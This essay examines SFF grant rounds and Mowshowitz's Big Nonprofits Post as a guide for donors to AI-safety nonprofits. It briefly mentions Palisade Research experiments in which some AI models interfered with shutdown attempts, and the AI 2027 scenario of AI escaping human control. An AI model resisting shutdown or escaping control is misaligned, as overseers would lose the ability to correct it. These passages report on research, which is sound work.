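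A separate round paid for research on AI chips. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes mechanisms that would let several parties check how others use their chips without exposing private information. Such checks could help countries or companies enforce an agreement on advanced AI. Four recommenders evaluated the applications. The round totaled $4.1 million: $2.7 million from Tallinn, $1 million from the Future of Life Institute and $0.4 million from the investor Blake Borgeson. The $19.01 million excludes both the chip money and the Initiative Committee money.

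### The next two rounds

In 2025, with Tallinn again the only donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in grants and expected $34.92 million to be distributed, compared with an estimate of $10 million to $20 million. About $9.7 million of the recommendations were matching pledges, a new kind of grant that recipients could collect only by raising money elsewhere, so the amount paid could be lower.

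The balance between the tracks also changed in 2025. Freedom Track recommenders directed $13.99 million, nearly as much as the Main Track's $14.97 million and several times the $2 million to $4 million SFF had estimated. The Fairness Track's total fell to $1.8 million. The Freedom Track's effect is clearest for MIRI, whose recommendation rose from $54,000 in 2024 to $1.61 million in 2025, almost all of it from that track.

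The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) named only Tallinn as the donor when it opened the 2026 round, but Moskovitz had joined by the time the results came out. The main round totaled $63.64 million, more than twice the top of SFF's estimate of $14 million to $28 million. The individual grants on SFF's list add up to roughly $34 million from Tallinn and $29 million from Moskovitz, so Tallinn's share alone exceeded the estimate.

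Moskovitz's money went to some of the groups that Todd had said Good Ventures would no longer fund. His largest grant was $3.01 million to Lightcone, and he gave $785,000 to the Foundation for American Innovation. Todd had expected the most pressing gaps to be better covered within a couple of years, and he was right about those two groups.

### What some recipients did next

The AI Futures Project, which received $505,000 in the 2024 round, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI systems speed up their own development and soon move beyond human control, and it reached readers far outside the AI safety field. Scott Alexander, one of its co-authors, was a Main Track recommender in the 2024 round, though $352,000 of the project's money came from the Freedom Track. SFF recommended another $2.04 million for the project in 2025, including a $500,000 matching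 pledge, and $1.31 million in 2026.

SFF recommended $288,000 in its 2024 round for the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for binding safety rules. In SFF's simulation, the center would have received another $90,000 only if the round grew by $10 million. It closed in 2025 after failing to raise enough money, and it does not appear in either later round.

Palisade Research published experiments in 2025 in which some AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down. Its SFF recommendation rose from $586,000 in 2024 to $1.13 million in 2025 and $1.84 million in 2026.

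Two organizations that received large grants in 2024 received smaller ones later. The Center for AI Safety's recommendation fell from $1.15 million to $289,000 in 2025, then rose to $492,000 in 2026. The Action Fund, the largest recipient of 2024, received $772,000 in 2025 and is not on the 2026 list.

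## How to use the Big Nonprofits Post

Mowshowitz published *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024) at the end of November, in time for year-end giving. After his first SFF round, in 2021, he had written mainly to encourage more organisations to apply. This time he had seen more good applicants than the round could fund, and he wanted other donors to find them. Nearly all the entries come from applications he read as a recommender. He added a few others, such as his own newsletter and Emergent Ventures, the economist Tyler Cowen's small-grants programme.

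Mowshowitz lists only organisations he thinks well of, and he describes even his lowest rating as high praise. Most SFF applicants did not make the list, and several organisations asked him to leave them out after he had written about them. A donor can therefore infer very little from an organisation's absence, since Mowshowitz may have disliked it, never looked at it properly, or removed it at its request.

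Mowshowitz warns that, except for organisations he already knew, he did not examine any of them as closely as a large donor should. He also warns that small donors who feel obliged to research everything may end up giving nothing, so the amount of checking should be in proportion to the sum donated.

### Reading an entry

Each entry gives an organisation's focus, its leader, how much funding it needs and how confident Mowshowitz is in it, followed by his comments. He includes the leader's name partly so that donors can check they have the right organisation. This is useful because some of the names are similar, such as SaferAI, which works on safety standards, and the Safe AI Forum, which the post lists as "Safer AI Forum".

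The funding levels are rough:

- **Low:** less than about $250,000 would probably cover everything the organisation needs.
- **Medium:** it would take between about $250,000 and $2 million.
- **High:** the organisation could probably make good use of more than $2 million.

Of the 74 entries, 44 are marked medium, 16 high and 11 low, and the other three needed no money. These labels show the size of the funding gap but not its urgency. A reader of the next edition objected that a tiny organisation about to close would be marked "Low", and that people skimming the list might think it didn't need their help. This is a flaw for small donors, because $20,000 could make the most difference to the low entries.

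High confidence means Mowshowitz knew enough to be sure an organisation was at least a good pick. He gave that rating to 33 entries, medium to 20 and low to 21.

| Group | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz's own projects | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-technical AI research and education | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| AI policy and diplomacy | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Machine learning alignment research | 6 | 2 | 3 |
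| Mathematics and decision theory | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Other projects, including technology | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Biological risk | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Regranters | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Talent funnels | 3 | 4 | 8 |

A low rating can have several causes, and donors who sort by rating and skip the comments will miss them. Transluce, a new AI research organisation, had a credible team, but its plans were so expensive that Mowshowitz would have needed a much deeper investigation to vouch for them. He had little faith that whole brain emulation, which Carbon Copies works on, would succeed in time, and he had not studied the science. No biology group got a high rating. In SecureDNA's case, he says this was because he had other priorities and no time to check.

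The format is least helpful to donors who have already chosen a cause. A donor who wants to fund lobbying for AI regulation would want to know which of the 15 policy entries is best and why the others fall short. Mowshowitz avoids precise rankings and does not discuss the organisations he rejected, so the donor still has to compare the entries.

### Four different verdicts

Mowshowitz judged the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, the clearest case of an application that made him think "shut up and take my money", even before he had tried the group's tabletop war game. He also wanted to reward its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and given up what looked like most of his net worth to keep his right to criticise the company. A reader asked what anyone from OpenAI had revealed since the company released former staff from their agreements. That is a fair question,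 but the argument for rewarding Kokotajlo rests on what he risked, regardless of what anyone revealed.

METR's entry shows why donors need to read the two ratings together. Mowshowitz had high confidence in METR and called it the gold standard for outside evaluations, but he also wrote that it needed no money because it had just received major funding. A donor who looked only at the confidence rating could have picked one of the few organisations on the list with no use for a donation.

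Mowshowitz gave medium confidence to MATS, the mentoring programme. By all accounts it was very good at its work, but he had reservations about whether training more researchers should be a priority. He wrote that donors who consider it a priority "should absolutely fund them", so the medium rating is too low for those donors.

The Long Term Future Fund makes grants, mostly to individuals working on existential risk from AI. Mowshowitz thought a decent share of its past grants had succeeded but wondered whether the last grants it made were much worse than the average. He also did not know whether its process was accurate and fair, whether it favoured insiders, or whether some people took the money and did nothing. He rated the fund low, and stressed that he really did not know these things and was not politely calling it bad.

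The fund told applicants to expect to spend one or two hours on an application, and said its evaluations took between ten minutes and ten hours. SFF's recommenders worked under similar pressure, and Mowshowitz had complained of insider bias there too, yet he gave SFF high confidence, perhaps because he had seen its process from the inside. A donor who has seen neither process has less reason to rate the two funds so differently.

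### Choosing for yourself

Mowshowitz first advises donors to fund what they themselves believe will help, and to ignore other people's views, including his, about which causes matter and which methods work. He wrote many of his entries with this in mind. For example, he did not think pausing AI development was close to the best policy, but told readers who did that they should be excited to fund PauseAI.

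This matters because the high ratings include both MIRI, which wants governments to agree to halt AI progress, and the Foundation for American Innovation, whose chief economist at first opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Anyone who divided a donation equally among the high ratings would fund groups that push AI policy in different directions. The advice is harder to follow for newcomers to the field, who may be reading the list because they have no theory of what works.

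He also tells donors to use what they know about people and projects that bigger funders have not noticed. The reason is adverse selection, since the organisations left after other funders have chosen are worse than average. Suppose 100 well-known organisations seek money and half are good. Large funders support 80 percent of the good ones and, by mistake, 30 percent of the bad ones. That leaves 10 good and 35 bad, so a later donor who chooses at random has a 22 percent chance of finding a good one. Among projects that no funder has examined, the chance would still be 50 percent.

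The argument depends on funders rejecting organisations for being bad. But in 2024 many had lost support because Good Ventures had stopped funding whole kinds of work. According to Mowshowitz, Open Philanthropy, which advised Good Ventures, would not fund Lightcone even though its own evaluators found the organisation highly effective. An outside donor therefore needs to know why an organisation is short of money. Relying on local knowledge is also risky, because it is usually knowledge of friends and colleagues, and a donor who funds them on that basis repeats the insider bias in SFF's round.

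### Giving without conditions

Mowshowitz recommends an unconditional grant when a donor knows someone who should clearly be left to get on with their work. People who must keep justifying themselves to funders lose time and start choosing work that is easy to explain. He cites himself as an example, since anonymous donors pay him to write full time and ask for nothing in return.

He is hardly neutral, but others describe a similar effect. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that organisations without enough money develop a "scarcity mindset" and become less ambitious, though that piece is itself an appeal for funds. Unconditional grants also carry the risk that someone takes the money and does nothing, which was Mowshowitz's worry about the Long Term Future Fund. He suggests giving them only to people the donor already has reason to trust, so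 the advice is useful mainly to well-connected donors.

### Beyond the next dollar

Economists and charity evaluators often tell donors to think on the margin, asking what one more dollar would achieve. Mowshowitz thinks donors who ask only this reward charities for putting their best work at risk. Suppose a charity has $100,000 in the bank and two projects that cost $100,000 each, one excellent and one mediocre. If it pays for the excellent project itself, it can offer donors only the mediocre one, and they decline. If it spends its own money on the mediocre project and announces that the excellent one will have to close, donors fund the excellent one and both projects go ahead.

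Mowshowitz's advice to "use decision theory" applies here, because a donor's choice also works as a policy that charities and other donors can predict and will plan around. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) says more bluntly that donors who always insist on paying only for what would otherwise fail are "defecting", because they leave everyone else to pay for things these donors also value.

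Large funders face the same problem, according to Lightcone Commons, the funding platform Habryka started. Investors want to be first into a good company because they get more equity for their money, but charitable funders want to be last, because if someone else pays for a project they can spend their money on something else. To solve this, the platform splits the cost of a shared grant in proportion to how much each funder gives in the round. If one funder gives $3 million and another $1 million, they pay $75,000 and $25,000 towards a $100,000 grant that both want.

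A donor acting alone has no such arrangement, so it is still worth asking which organisations would otherwise fail. Mowshowitz rated his confidence in the Center for AI Policy as high, and it closed the next year for lack of money. He uses marginal reasoning himself when he steers donors away from METR. His rule makes most sense as a limit on that reasoning, meaning that donors should pay a fair share of good organisations' ordinary costs and not save everything for emergencies.

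For similar reasons, he wants donors to reward exceptional past work by giving more than the next project alone would justify. But a reward encourages people only if they expect it, and one donor's cheque won't create that expectation. In the 2025 edition, he hopes such rewards will become a tradition.

### Training people and passing money on

Talent funnels account for 15 of the 74 entries and 8 of the 21 low ratings. Mowshowitz asked why the field needed more trained people when so many good organisations could not raise enough money to use the talent they had. He made an exception for leaders and managers, who he thought were scarce almost everywhere. In 2021, when money was plentiful, he had asked the Indian branch of Emergent Ventures to apply and given it a grant.

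He still had high confidence in AI Safety Camp, where participants work on a concrete project, and in the Center for Law and AI Risk, which offers academics small stipends to move into the field. He liked the Center's approach because universities already pay most of an academic's costs, so the programme does not add another person who needs charitable funding.

The case for talent funnels depends more on how much money will be available in a year or two, when people who start training today will need jobs, than on how much is available now. Mowshowitz acknowledged in 2025 that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic would soon be able to sell shares and give much more away. According to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (2026), Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity. Kling (2026),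 in *Nonprofit Links, 6/23/2026*, quotes a rough estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's founders and employees and the OpenAI Foundation together intend to give about $37 billion more a year.

Only part of that money will go to AI safety, but even a small part would be much larger than SFF's rounds. If the money arrives, 2024 was a good time to train people, and Mowshowitz's argument looks weaker now than it did then. In 2025 he said he was still sceptical of talent funnels, but less than before. He also had a new worry that their graduates would join AI companies and make the models more powerful.

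Regranters, which take in donations and pass them on as grants, did poorly for a different reason. As a recommender, Mowshowitz could send money straight to organisations he liked, and he saw no reason to expect a regranter to choose better. He thought regranters were clearly the wrong choice within SFF but reasonable for outside donors with little time, because they save effort and can make small, well-targeted grants. His own pick for a large sum was SFF, but this doesn't help most readers because by 2025 SFF was asking new funders for at least $250,000.

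### Where the round disagreed

Main Track recommenders were far more confident in both kinds of organisation than Mowshowitz was. The Tarbell Fellowship for journalists and Longview Philanthropy each received more than $500,000 in the round, but he gave both a low confidence rating. He was not sure that AI journalism needed more investment, and said he never ran short of material for his newsletter. Longview wanted money for conferences aimed at people who give away more than $1 million a year, and he wondered why people that rich could not pay for the conferences themselves.

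The question about Longview is a good one. The argument about Tarbell is less convincing, because having plenty of AI news to read does not mean that enough reporters are investigating AI companies. In 2025 Mowshowitz raised Tarbell to medium confidence and wrote that he would be fine with giving it a lot more money. He kept Longview at low confidence, though he said he would find its analysis useful. By then Longview was no longer seeking donations for itself.

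The Charter Cities Institute, which two recommenders had publicly disowned, got a medium rating. Mowshowitz recommended it to people who do not expect AI to transform the world soon. This supports the milder explanation of the recommenders' objections, that the institute was a poor fit for a round mostly about AI.

### Conflicts and mistakes

Mowshowitz put his own organisation, Balsa Research, first, followed by his newsletter, and gave both high confidence. He was open about it ("I make the rules here") and told readers they could skip the section. He also disclosed these ties:

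- **Lightcone Infrastructure (high confidence):** he sat on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which used to be Lightcone's umbrella organisation, and had long relationships with the people running it.
- **Good Ancestor Foundation (high confidence):** it helps to arrange the funding for his writing.
- **Manifund (medium confidence):** he is one of the people who choose grants for it.

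Psychosecurity Ethics, which holds summits on AI and psychological manipulation, also got high confidence. The entry names its leader as "Neil Watson", evidently a misspelling of Nell Watson, Mowshowitz's fellow recommender on the Freedom Track. He wrote that he was excited to help fund the project but didn't disclose that connection. This mattered little to donors, since he said the project needed no money at the time, but readers should have been told. His entry for SFF also leaves out the $200,000 gift from its Initiative Committee.

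Readers found other mistakes. Mowshowitz had urged donors to help Roman Yampolskiy, who runs a cybersecurity lab at the University of Louisville, pursue a PhD. A commenter pointed out that Yampolskiy was already a professor. According to the 2025 entry, Yampolskiy wants to support PhD students, which suggests that Mowshowitz had misread the request. Mowshowitz had also listed the Centre for Long-Term Resilience as part of Founders Pledge, which only recommends it. The Yampolskiy error is harder to forgive than misspelt names in such a long list, because Mowshowitz had high confidence in the entry and misdescribed what the money was for.

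The sharpest dispute in the comments was over Orthogonal, a small group trying to make AI safe through agent foundations, the mathematical study of how ideal agents would reason and act. One reader agreed with the high rating and hoped to work there one day. Another had stopped following the group after deciding its members misunderstood basic mathematics, including expected value, but admitted that this was more than a year earlier. A third, who had dealt with the group, replied that it had improved a lot and that its private shorthand made its work hard for outsiders to follow.

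None of them gave evidence that a donor could check. Mowshowitz called Orthogonal a long shot and noted that his sources had become less enthusiastic, yet he kept the rating at high in 2025. He seems confident that the gamble is worth taking, which is very different from being confident that the research is sound.

### The 2025 edition and after

The 2025 edition draws on both the 2024 and 2025 rounds and includes some organisations that applied to neither. It has a companion website where donors can search the list and sort it by mission, funding needed or confidence. Mowshowitz applied a stricter standard for inclusion because the first edition was so long, but the list still grew to 83 entries. He dropped six entries and added fifteen, one of them a second entry for an organisation already on the list.

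Mowshowitz dropped PauseAI, among others, and gave no reason. He had decided to leave out, without comment, any organisation that he thought was a poor use of further money even within its own field, or that his full opinion would probably hurt. This is kind to the organisations, but donors cannot tell whether he changed his mind about PauseAI or it asked to be removed.

Lightcone became Mowshowitz's top pick across all categories, and he again disclosed his ties to it. He thought it could use more than ten times its annual costs of about $3 million, partly to pay off the mortgage on Lighthaven, its conference venue in Berkeley, and to buy neighbouring buildings. The AI Futures Project kept its high rating but no longer needed money. METR, which had previously needed nothing, now needed more than $2 million. He lowered the Centre for Long-Term Resilience to low confidence, partly because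 he worried that its policy requests were too moderate.

Mowshowitz also warned wealthy donors that they could become targets for fundraisers. He wrote that Tallinn created SFF largely so he could honestly tell people the decisions weren't his to make, and so talk to them without wondering whether they wanted his money.

There is no 2026 edition. On 1 December 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that he had not had time to update the list and offered a shorter set of recommendations after a fundraising letter from Balsa. The entries go out of date quickly. For example, he listed Balsa's funding need as low in 2024 and medium in 2025. In the letter, Balsa asks for $650,000, most of it to hire analysts and other staff for its campaign against the Jones Act, a law that restricts shipping between American ports. A donor using the 2025 list now should ask an organisation what it needs before giving.
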